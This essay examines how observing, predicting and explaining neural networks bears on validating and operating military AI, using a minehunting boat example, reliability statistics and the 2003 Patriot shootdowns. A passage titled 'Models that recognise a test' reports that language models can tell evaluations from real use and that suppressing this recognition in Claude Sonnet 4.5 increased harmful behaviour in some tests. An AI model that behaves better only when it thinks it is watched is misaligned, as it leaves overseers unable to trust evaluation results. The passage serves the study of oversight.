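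Cammarata blames much of the remaining confusion on weak tools and on flaws in the network's architecture. Almost no units in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. He finds that researchers can interpret 99% to 100% of these units after later improvements to the architecture, with no change in the network's size or training data. He writes that researchers can now understand most units in models with up to trillions of weights, though he calls the essay a working hypothesis.

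*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from November by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), supports this for language models. The Goodfire team found that units are active in only a small share of cases and that short descriptions fit them. They tested the descriptions in several ways, including using them to predict when a unit would activate. Some units still have more than one role, such as one for Colorado that occasionally responds to tornadoes.

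If these findings hold up, the first obstacle to explanation, units with several unrelated roles, is much smaller than most researchers believed. But *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts current understanding of the best models' inner workings below 0.01%. Cammarata and Hilton may be measuring different things, since someone could know what most of a model's units respond to and still understand very little of how they work together to produce an answer.

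*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey published in July, concludes that networks contain structure that researchers can find, test and modify. According to the survey, the main open question is whether methods that work on narrow tasks and small networks will also work on the largest models.

Two leading teams have turned to more immediate problems. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) describe how their team at Google DeepMind moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Anthropic's team long aimed to understand networks completely, but in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that it now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because of concern that models' written reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring them. Lindsey doesn't present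 this change as proof that complete understanding is impossible.

### Are visible parameters enough?

A 2023 article on autonomous weapons in the journal *AI and Ethics* contradicts this argument. It holds that if everyone could fully observe a machine-learning algorithm's parameters, the algorithm would be explainable and traceable, and its behaviour would be predictable in principle, even to an enemy.

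Someone who has a network's weights can predict how it will score a given picture without being able to explain the score. An enemy who captured the boat could feed its network simulated pictures of new mines until one scored well below 0.5, without learning why. But this only works for pictures that someone already has or can simulate. The boat's own crew have the weights and still can't predict tomorrow's scores, because they don't know what the seabed will look like.

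The point about explanation is weaker, given the article's own definitions. It calls a process traceable if people can link its outputs to its inputs, and explainable if they can also express that link in meaningful words. The weights provide the link, but expressing it in words takes further work. The article later says that deep neural networks are currently too complex to explain, and argues that armed forces should sometimes use them anyway.

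Reading the weights is enough to explain a very simple algorithm. A reader can see from the weights 2, 1 and −3 that the toy unit responds to a bright patch with a shadow beside it. This stops being possible somewhere between three weights and 5.5 million, and the addition network suggests that 200,000 is already too many to understand by reading alone.

### Is inscrutability a fallacy?

Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that no computer system is wholly inscrutable, because people build each one for a purpose. They choose its goals, data and methods, and decide when it is good enough to use. Investigators can ask them to justify those choices, and can examine the system's inputs, outputs and effects. If the developers applied machine learning to some data without considering what the result should capture, Kroll calls this malpractice rather than inscrutability.

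Kroll gives the example of a lender whose model learns that well-dressed people tend to repay their loans. Nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and applicants could easily exploit the rule, so competent reviewers should reject the model. Kroll is also wary of explanations for individual outputs, because a computer can produce an explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, and people tend to believe computer output.

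This is a good reason not to let a supplier use complexity as an excuse. In the boat's case, the design records might show that the training pictures included hardly any rippled sand, that the supplier knew this and that a particular officer accepted the risk. A board of inquiry might find these facts more useful than any information about the network's units.

However, the records could not show why this particular mine scored 0.12. If engineers repeated the training from different random starting weights, they would probably get a slightly different network, which might flag the mine. The same design choices could have produced either result, so they can't fully explain why this network did not flag it.

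Kroll would probably reply that this is the wrong question, since he thinks careful testing matters much more than knowledge of mechanisms. Although he says people can always examine and explain a system's mechanisms, he concedes that learned systems are generally hard to understand at that level. He adds that disclosing a program's code is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding it, and so agrees that observation alone does not explain a system.

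Pégny and Ibnouhsein note that even the supplier of a deep-learning system may be unable to explain in detail how the system reached a decision. Someone denied a loan or release from custody by such a system could then contest the use of the model as a whole, but not the decision itself.

### Will better tools close the gap?

Cammarata thinks the outlook for understanding networks may be far better than he had feared, and progress since 2023 gives some grounds for optimism. Engineers might also design networks to be easier to explain. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* suggests training them to keep most units inactive, to divide the work into separate modules, or to reason through concepts that people have chosen.

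Better tools may well make large networks explicable, but observing a network's numbers is not enough to explain it. A person or program also has to propose an account of what the network is doing and test it by changing parts of the network.

Clearly labelling every unit would not be enough to explain an algorithm either. Most of the features in Anthropic's graphs already have labels that people can understand, but the graph for a single prompt is still too complicated to understand without further simplification. Another AI system could simplify it, but people would then have to check that the summary was faithful, and Méloux and colleagues found that thousands of incompatible explanations can pass tests of this kind.

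### Not explained by observation alone

Observing a large neural network does not by itself explain it. Whether anyone can explain it depends on the methods available, the effort people put in and how much of its behaviour they want to cover. Some people say that neural networks can never be explained, but the addition network is a counterexample, and so is Claude 3.5 Haiku for parts of its behaviour.

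A network can therefore become more explicable without becoming more observable, as the multiplication network did when researchers found the right way to order the numbers. Researchers could also later explain why the boat missed the mine, if the navy has kept the weights and the sonar picture.

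## What each property contributes to validating a system

Researchers could take years to fully explain the minehunting boat's network, and the navy must decide sooner whether to use it. Validation can start without a full explanation, but its progress depends on what the evaluators can observe, predict and explain at each step.

Evaluators often set out their reasons for approving a system in an assurance case, which *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021) defines as a collection of explicit arguments that the system is trustworthy enough for its intended use. Tate wrote the paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a process of this kind for the US Department of Defense. Developers begin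 with one broad claim, roughly that the system will do its job within a stated scope without unacceptable risk, then break it into smaller claims and collect evidence for each.

### Writing the specification

One of the smaller claims about the boat might be that the network flags at least 90% of mines up to 75 metres from the sonar, on sand with ripples no higher than 20 centimetres. The 90% is the acceptance criterion, and the conditions are the operating envelope. Both depend on predictability, because the navy is stating what it expects the boat to do, where and how often.

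Kapusta and colleagues leave the figures to each programme. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, suggest that the right figure depends on what the system does. A 5% error rate might be tolerable in a system that only makes recommendations but not in one that controls a weapon.

The specification also has to cover the crew. Tate counts a system as trustworthy only if the people who work with it will dependably use it correctly. He mentions AI tools for reading medical scans that helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments. In ordinary clinics, the tools raised costs without improving detection rates, perhaps because people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. The navy therefore needs a separate claim about how often a tired crew will notice a flag and act on it, and testing the network alone can't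 support that claim.

### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose the network misses a mine with probability p, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of no misses in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a long run without a miss would be very unlikely. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a run would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

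When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who report operations without complications. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can claim only that the death rate is probably below 3%.

To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. A team that laid and recovered ten dummy mines a day would take more than eight years to run them. A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, so the team would then need about 47,000 trials in total. A network that flags 91 of the 100 mines in a reference set meets a specification that asks for 90 of them, but this result only supports the claim that it would find at least about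 85% of similar mines. Showing that it would find 90% of similar mines takes more evidence.

A large enough test can allow for failures. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) gives the example of a system that recognises stop signs on German roads. In a test on 100,000 pictures, the system can miss up to 148 signs and still meet the evaluator's target for safety-related failures.

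After a failure, engineers usually repair the fault and restart the count of failure-free trials from zero. This assumes that the repair worked and caused no new faults. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing. The number of trials required also depends heavily on the evaluator's starting assumptions. In one of the paper's examples, the evaluator needs 4,602 trials without a failure under conventional assumptions, but between about 47,000 and 52,000 under a more cautious method.

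Armed forces already field equipment whose failure rates are too low to measure by testing. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), another IDA paper, gives the example of systems containing explosives or other energetic materials. Analysts typically have to show that the chance of a catastrophic failure is below one in a million or one in ten million. By the 3/n rule, testing for one in a million would take three million trials. Analysts can do without those trials because they understand what would have to go wrong for the system to fail. Nobody has that kind of evidence for the boat's network.

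### When the result no longer applies

The derivation assumes that trials are independent, which is often false. If a team cuts 30,000 squares from repeated passes over the same 50 mines, it has far less evidence than 30,000 independent trials would provide. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) treats the degree of dependence between trials as something else the assessor is uncertain about.

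The same problem affects a fleet. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly all at once. If two boats each miss 9% of mines independently, they will both miss a given mine about 0.8% of the time. If they run identical networks and see the mine from the same side, that figure could be close to 9%, and the second boat would then find almost none of the mines the first one missed.

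The trials also have to represent real use, because distribution shift can invalidate the result even if the network never changes. Suppose the network has 30,000 trials without a miss, but only 300 of them were over ripples. For ripples alone, the upper bound on the miss rate is 3/300, or 1%. In a strait where 70% of the seabed is rippled, the trials are therefore consistent with a miss rate as high as 0.7%, 70 times the 1 in 10,000 they seemed to establish.

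*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) notes that ordinary accuracy testing assumes that the test set matches operational use. According to *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), existing test cases often do not, and collecting enough labelled examples is so slow that testers do best to add simulations. Simulated data may not match operational use either. Denis and Varenne (2022), in *Interprétabilité et explicabilité de phénomènes prédits par de l'apprentissage machine*, describe a network that reads magnetic maps of the ground, which can reveal munitions buried in a beach. Real maps are expensive and mostly confidential, so the developers trained it on simulated ones that they hoped were general enough. Sparrow and colleagues doubt that testers can know the right mix of conditions for an autonomous system, even when no enemy is trying to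 change that mix.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) distinguishes tests that look for as many failures as possible from tests that estimate how often failures will happen. If an evaluator finds 40 misses by searching for the hardest ripples, they learn where the boat is weak, but they can't use the 40 to calculate a miss rate for the strait.

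After each software update, evaluators have to work out how much of the old evidence still applies. *Addressing Components' Evolvement and Execution Behavior to Measure Component-Based Software Reliability* points out that a black-box reliability estimate requires retesting the whole system after someone replaces a component, because the earlier failure data no longer describe the system. If the supplier retrained the boat's network every month, the navy would need a thousand new trials a day to support a claim of 1 in 10,000.

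The navy could instead rerun the new network on stored sonar pictures, which takes minutes. This works for a detector that only analyses pictures, but less well for a boat that chooses its own route, because a recording can't show what the sonar would have picked up if the boat had turned for a better view. The pictures also become less informative with each reuse. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) notes that developers may already have adjusted a system to pass this kind of test.

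### Good scores for the wrong reasons

Teachers of machine learning have long told a story, probably a legend, about a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. In the story, the network sorted the test photographs perfectly but failed in the field. It had learned to recognise the weather, because the photographs with tanks showed cloudy days and those without tanks showed sunny days. Gwern Branwen collected many versions of the story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, found that they disagree about basic details, and found no record of the experiment.

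Good evidence exists for a similar case with horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin and colleagues examined an image classifier that used Fisher vectors rather than a neural network and performed well on a standard collection of photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection had a source tag, a line of text in the corner crediting the photograph. Heat maps for these pictures marked the tag instead of the horse.

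The team confirmed this by experiment. When they removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, it labelled the car a horse. The test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures, so many of them had the tag too. More pictures from that source would have made the score more precise without revealing the fault. The score was a poor predictor of how well the classifier would work on untagged pictures, and finding out why required an explanation of the classifier's outputs.

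Testers can vary the conditions that ought to affect a black box without knowing whether the system responds to them. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, Bieber and colleagues, 2020), an Institute for Defense Analyses study of how to test autonomous systems, regards this as a central difficulty. By contrast, test pilots can fly an aircraft near the limits of its permitted speeds and heights and infer that it is safe in between, because engineers know from aerodynamics what affects its flight.

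One example is a self-driving car that learns to find the edge of a road from the rise in the ground beside it, such as a kerb or a bank. It would pass every test in places where roads have such edges. At a cliff the ground doesn't rise, so the car would drive off. The car would be using the same cue as before, even though the accident would look like a sudden breakdown. Testers who knew about the cue could have predicted the accident without testing the car near a cliff.

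Porter and colleagues therefore advise testers to look for behaviour they did not predict, even when it is good. If the boat unexpectedly finds every mine in thick weed, the testers have misunderstood something, and their other forecasts may be wrong. A navy can plan more easily around poor performance that it expects, as with the harbour detector that failed only in fog.

Testers need fewer trials when they understand a system better. Porter and colleagues compare a simple pressure mine with one that combines several sensors to choose its target. Both make the same decision, but testers don't have to try the pressure mine on every kind of vehicle to know that it can't distinguish a tank from a bus.

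Developers can make a system easier to understand in this way by dividing it into parts. In a design that Porter and colleagues sketch, one small network turns pixels into edges, another turns edges into corners, and later ones assemble shapes and recognise objects. Testers may not know how each network does its job, but they know what it should produce. They can feed made-up edges to the second network and check the corners it produces. They can then test longer and longer chains, because faults can arise in how the networks work together.

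### Looking inside to find a fault

Suppose a trial boat passes over a dummy mine and the crew see nothing on the screen. The sonar may have received no echo, the network may have given the echo a low score, or the display software may have failed to show the network's alert. These failures look the same to the crew, but if the boat stored the sonar picture and the score, an engineer can tell them apart in a few minutes and know which supplier to call.

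Sparrow and colleagues divide an autonomous system's work into perceiving its surroundings, reasoning about them and selecting an action, and recommend instruments that record the results of each stage. They discuss an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Writing before investigators had finished, they could only list possible causes. The software might have misidentified the woman as something harmless, misjudged her position, wrongly calculated that she would be out of the way in time, or left the braking to the human driver because it raised too many false alarms.

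The US National Transportation Safety Board later reconstructed the event from the car's records. The sensors had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the record of her earlier movement, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians away from a crossing. A tester who knew only that the car had failed to stop could not have told the company which of these faults to repair.

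Sparrow and colleagues want diagnosis to separate faults that engineers can fix from faults that involve a trade-off. If the boat's detector misses mines because its threshold is too high, engineers could lower it from 0.5 to 0.1. That would have caught the mine that scored 0.12, but it might also flag half the rocks in the strait. Some faults can't be repaired. For example, if a mine half-buried in gravel produces the same sonar picture as a stone, a better network still won't find it with that sonar.

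Testers need legal access to these records as well as instruments to make them. Porter and colleagues report that suppliers' claims of commercial secrecy had already prevented testers from seeing how several otherwise transparent systems worked. They recommend that the military buy rights to the decision software and the data it generates, and that developers build recorders into each system.

### Models that recognise a test

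The boat's detector gives the same score to the same sonar picture in a trial and in a war. A language model may be less consistent, because the wording of a task can reveal that it is a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the one from a test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

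If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the 3/n rule does not hold however many trials there are, because none of them represents real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that models had become more likely over the previous year to distinguish tests from real use.

In September 2025, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test in about 13% of the conversations in one automated set of tests. Even a low rate would not have ruled out an effect on its behaviour, because a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. The researchers therefore examined the model's activations. They identified patterns that seemed to represent fake or suspicious situations, suppressed them while the model ran, and repeated the tests. Harmful behaviour became more common in some cases. Anthropic concluded that its test results were weaker evidence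 than they had seemed, though not worthless.

Testing outputs alone could not replace this use of observability. It still depends on interpretation, because a pattern that researchers label "fake scenario" may also affect other behaviour, so suppressing it may change more than they intended. The problem of models recognising tests had grown by February 2026. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the testing organisation Apollo Research found that an early version of the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments.

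A navy that used a language model to plan the boat's searches would have the same difficulty. It could make trials harder to recognise by using wording, maps and message traffic from real operations, and by having the model plan real searches while a person makes the decisions.

### Proof without explanation

For some networks, mathematicians and engineers can prove how the network will behave without testing every input or knowing what its units represent. The toy unit with weights 2, 1 and −3 and b = −1 shows the idea. Suppose the first pixel lies between 0.8 and 1, the second between 0.7 and 0.9, and the third between 0 and 0.2. The lowest possible total is

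2 × 0.8 + 0.7 − 3 × 0.2 − 1 = 0.7

and the highest is

2 × 1 + 0.9 − 3 × 0 − 1 = 1.9

The two calculations therefore show that the activation is between 0.7 and 1.9 for every picture in that range. No amount of testing could show this, because the number of possible pictures is unlimited.

Katz and colleagues did this for a real application in *Reluplex* (2017). ACAS Xu is a system that advises uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers had calculated the best advice for each situation, but the resulting table took up about two gigabytes, too much for some aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to imitate the table in less than three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice: do nothing, turn weakly left or right, or turn strongly left or right.

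Checking a network with 300 units is difficult because each unit can be on (positive activation) or off (zero activation), which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. Katz and colleagues' program leaves most units undecided and splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary.

Researchers used a program to check ten properties of neural networks that advise aircraft. It proved that if another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching, the network will never advise doing nothing. This proof covered all 42 networks to which the property applied. Another property concerned keeping to earlier advice when the aircraft are far apart in height, and the program found an input for which a network violated it. Some of the other checks ran out of time.

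The team observed every weight and obtained a forecast that held without exception under its stated conditions. They did not have to explain why the networks selected one turn over another. However, the proofs covered only certain properties of the networks, not the sensors that supply the five numbers or the aircraft that has to make the turn.

Later tools are much faster. In VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for such programs, the best entries now settle nearly all of the standard ACAS Xu questions within about two minutes each. One of the most successful, α,β-CROWN, can also handle some image networks with millions of weights. For these networks, the programs mostly prove that small changes to a particular picture cannot change the answer. The proofs can fail if the program ignores small rounding errors. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia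 and Rinard found inputs that violated a verification program's guarantees for this reason.

For the boat, such a tool might prove that changing each pixel of a stored picture by less than 0.001 would never push a mine's score below 0.5. It could not prove that the network finds mines on rippled sand, because someone would first have to define mathematically which of all possible pictures contain a mine. The navy needed machine learning because no one can write that definition. The ACAS Xu team could write down its properties because distance and direction already mean something to a pilot.

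### The dispute over unexplained systems

Where proof isn't feasible, the navy has to decide whether good test results are enough. Denis and Varenne (2019), in *Interprétabilité et explicabilité pour l'apprentissage machine*, argue that validating a learned system is a different kind of task from validating a scientific model. They compare two ways of predicting how fast water flows in a channel. A physicist can write a program that solves the equations of fluid motion, then use measurements to adjust and check it. A machine-learning engineer uses measurements to build the program itself.

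Verifying the physicist's program means checking whether it solves the equations correctly, and validating it means checking whether they were the right equations and inputs. Since the program is supposed to explain the flow, an evaluator can also check whether each step in the calculation roughly corresponds to something the water does. The learned program relies on correlations and is not meant to represent causes. Its evaluators verify that it is accurate and works on new data, and validate it by justifying the design choices, such as which variables to include.

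The difference matters most outside the test conditions. The same laws of physics govern sound over sand and rock, so a program that calculates sonar echoes from those laws should work over both, provided someone has measured how rock reflects sound. The network's success over sand gives no such reason to trust it over rock. Denis and Varenne call it a kind of sophism to treat a model as true to reality merely because it predicts well.

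They add that explaining how a network works does not explain the thing it predicts. An engineer who found that the boat's network relies on a certain pattern of stripes would still have to find out whether the stripes are a feature of mines or only of the training pictures. They also worry about explanations that persuade users more than they inform them. Tate treats an explanation as only one piece of evidence in an assurance case.

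In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that a separate explanation can't be completely faithful to a black box, because a completely faithful explanation could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the system in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and users may not know which those are. She would rather developers build models that people can understand from the start.

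Rudin argues, against the usual objection, that interpretable models are often no less accurate than opaque ones, especially for data with meaningful variables, such as medical or criminal records. Many models usually fit the same data about equally well, so there is a fair chance that one of them is simple. For images, she and her colleagues built a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a picture with parts of its training pictures, and displays the comparisons. A sonar version might show the crew an earlier mine whose shadow resembled that of the new object. Rudin accepts that interpretable models can take more work and expertise to build.

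In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues for relying on tested accuracy. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they prescribed lithium for mood disorders without knowing how it worked either. Medical theories of cause and effect have often been incomplete or wrong, so a convincing explanation can be a worse guide than a careful trial. London would require developers to show that a system is accurate in a specific use, and would discourage people from using it for anything else.

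London's argument supports using the mine-hunting boat on the kinds of seabed and mine that appeared in its trials, but his own restriction would rule out using it on a new type of mine. This is a bigger limitation in war than in most of medicine. Bacteria evolve resistance to drugs, but an enemy can deliberately redesign its mines after seeing the boat miss one.

Rudin's argument is strongest when an interpretable model performs about as well as a black box. A navy can check this by commissioning an interpretable model and testing it and the black box on the same pictures. If the interpretable model found 90% of mines and the black box 91%, the black box would be hard to justify. If the interpretable model found only 70%, rejecting the black box would leave many more mines in the water.

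Porter and colleagues are closer to Rudin about the danger of untested conditions, but they do not conclude that armed forces must reject every black box. They think testers who can't find out how a system makes decisions should be honest about how much assurance a given budget will buy. Sparrow and colleagues are stricter about complex autonomous systems. They think nobody can validate these with black-box tests and mission results alone. The boat's detector only scores pictures, so it is simpler than the systems they have in mind. Tested accuracy can therefore be enough to approve it for conditions close to those of its trials, but approving it for less similar conditions requires new trials or some knowledge of what the network responds to.

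### Approval and monitoring in use

If the trials support the 90% claim only on flat sand and low ripples, the navy can approve the boat for those conditions and use divers or another sonar for the rest of the strait. Kapusta and colleagues require the people responsible to formally accept the assurance case, and the acceptance lasts only while the system stays within its scope and its risks remain acceptable.

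Approval can also come in stages. For systems that are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate, Porter and colleagues propose the approach hospitals take with junior doctors, who start with the least risky work under supervision. The boat might begin by flagging possible mines for the crew to check. Meanwhile, it could record which areas it would have declared clear, and the navy could compare these with what divers found there. If its record was good, the navy could gradually allow it to do more. Browne and Bailey explain that one successful demonstration is a poor substitute for this, because a prototype can reach level 7 on the nine-level scale the US military uses for new technology by working in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

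Once the boat is in service, the navy depends on observability to know whether the approval still applies. Kapusta and colleagues list the things to monitor, including the system's performance, its surroundings and signs that the incoming data have changed. The boat's software could measure the height of the ripples in each picture and warn the crew when the height exceeds 20 centimetres.

Monitoring of this kind can show that conditions have changed, but it can't count the mines the boat has missed, because nobody knows about them yet. The simulated objects that Guerneve and colleagues inserted into sonar images offer a partial solution. If the crew inserted 1,000 simulated mines during a search and the network found only 700, they would know not to rely on the 90% figure that day and would have a reason to search the area again by another method.

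A change in the system can end the approval, just as a change in the sea can. Kapusta and colleagues recommend reassessing the system at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever someone identifies a new risk, and they treat retraining as a common kind of modification. They also call for a procedure to check that every deployed system runs the correct version. Without this check, the navy could have a sound assurance case for one network while using a different one to search the strait.

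## What operators gain from seeing, anticipating and understanding a machine

Once the navy has approved the minehunting boat, much depends on a crew who may never read the assurance case. They have a screen, a radio link and perhaps a few seconds for each decision. Researchers who study how people work with machines draw their own distinction between observing, predicting and explaining, starting from what such a crew needs to act.

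### Machines as teammates

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) proposes a method for designing robots that work with people instead of simply replacing them. One of its examples is a blind person with a guide dog. The dog helps the person get around obstacles, but the person now needs a way to tell it where to go. The boat creates new needs too. The crew use it because they can't see the seabed, and they then have to know whether its sonar is working, where it will turn next and how to send it back over a doubtful patch.

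Johnson and colleagues sort these needs into observability, predictability and directability. A teammate is observable if it shows others the relevant parts of its status and its knowledge of the task and surroundings. It is predictable if others can rely on its actions when they plan their own. It is directable if it can direct others and be directed by them, whether through an order or something as mild as a warning. These needs apply in both directions, so the boat should also be able to register that the crew have put a diver in the water.

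"Observability" has a narrower meaning here than in control theory or an audit. For the crew, a light that comes on when the sonar fails matters more than access to the model's weights. Johnson and colleagues also want designers to provide only enough of each property, because too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

Explicability is not on their list. They discuss an earlier field study in which scientists working with a robot in a desert had trouble understanding why it made certain decisions, and they class this as a problem of prediction. That is reasonable for a team in the middle of a job, which needs the robot's reasons mainly to predict what it will do next, but it would be less useful to a board of inquiry investigating what the robot had already done.

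The evidence for the method is encouraging but limited. Johnson and colleagues used it in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 contest in which 26 teams from eight countries controlled a simulated disaster-response robot through three tasks. Their team came first, but the result doesn't show how much of their success came from the method rather than the team's skill.

The Defense Science Board (2016), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, adopted all three terms in its study of autonomy, citing Johnson and colleagues, and added auditability. An auditable machine can preserve and communicate a tamper-proof, understandable record of the reasoning behind its actions. A complete log of activations would meet only half of this definition, because few people could understand it. Auditability therefore combines traceability and explicability. It helps after the event, whereas the crew need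 the other three properties during it. The board also asks whether a "black box" audit trail would increase trust, confusingly using the term for something like a flight recorder.

The study adds that a machine can display its current state well but give too little indication of what it will do next. It cites airline accidents of the 1990s in which the pilots were trying to stay on the approach path while the flight computer was commanding a climb for another landing attempt. An altimeter would show that conflict only after the climb had begun.

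### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The Patriot is a ground-based missile system. Its computer classifies objects in the air by criteria that people wrote, so an engineer could in principle explain any classification.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how this worked in practice. Early on 23 March, local time, a Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait had just begun to descend. Its flight path met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and a symbol on the battery's screen showed one coming straight at the Patriot crew. The battery sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply, and the crew fired in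 self-defence.

The inquiry attributed the classification to very broad criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. A descending aircraft that did not answer the challenge met these criteria. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

None of this helped the crew at the time. A symbol alone does not show how well a track fits the criteria. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the other air traffic. They also lacked the codes for a second, simpler identification system that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's crew lacked information too. Their transponder, which should have answered the challenge, had a fault, most likely a loss of power, and some power failures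 produced no warning in the cockpit. The airmen could follow the procedures for flying home without a working transponder only if they knew it had failed.

The Patriot crew also had no good way to anticipate the computer's mistake. The inquiry found that if they had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army Research Laboratory review of the system's human side, reports that operational tests had already shown the computer misclassifying targets. Testers could therefore have predicted such errors in general terms, but the information never reached the operators' training, which taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. An Army briefing quoted in *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) adds that after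 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles, operators had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft.

The crew had about a minute to decide according to the Ministry of Defence, but less than ten seconds according to Hawley. These figures may cover different parts of the engagement. Even a minute leaves little time to study an explanation, so the crew had to learn what they needed to know about the criteria before the battle. US Central Command concluded that the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

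In April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre all took the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. Agreement among three groups is much weaker confirmation if they are all looking at the output of similar equipment.

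A separate task force of the Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed the Patriot's record and found three main shortfalls: the identification system performed very poorly, air defence units shared too little information, and the Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks better than the war it was in. Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If q is the chance that a sortie ends in a mistaken engagement, the share of engagements with a real missile at the other end is

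9 / (9 + 41,000q)

Two mistakes in 41,000 sorties make q about 1 in 20,500. Even with q that low, the formula gives 9/11, or 82%, so nearly one engagement in five was a mistake. With the same q and 900 missiles, the share of correct engagements would have been 99.8%. An operator would have been right to trust the computer in the war its designers expected, but dangerously wrong to trust the same computer in this one.

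The task force recommended giving operators more control, with new displays, software and training to support it. It also cautioned that investigators often had too little data to establish the exact causes of such incidents. An accident can therefore remain partly unexplained even when the rules of the system involved are explicable.

Hawley's account suggests that putting a person in charge is not enough. The Patriot's developers assumed that operators would make up for its known classification errors, but nobody tested whether they could. When the Army later tried out new software and a new command post, simulated friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003 were still common, partly because the crews' training was again inadequate. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by a US advocacy group, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is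 in service, and recommends certification before the government awards a contract. The Patriot's history mostly supports that argument, though an army can still change training after a system enters service.

### Does showing more help?

The Patriot crews had too little information, but experiments only partly support the idea that operators should see as much as possible of how a system works.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a simple formula. The formula used either two or eight facts about each flat, and only some people could see its weights.

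People who saw the weights of the two-fact formula were best at predicting the price it would give. But they did not follow its advice more closely, and seeing the weights made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, such as an inflated price for a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The proposed explanation is information overload. When the display pointed out what was unusual about such a flat, the disadvantage largely disappeared. A warning that the ripples are higher than any in the trials may therefore help the boat's crew more than seeing how the network works.

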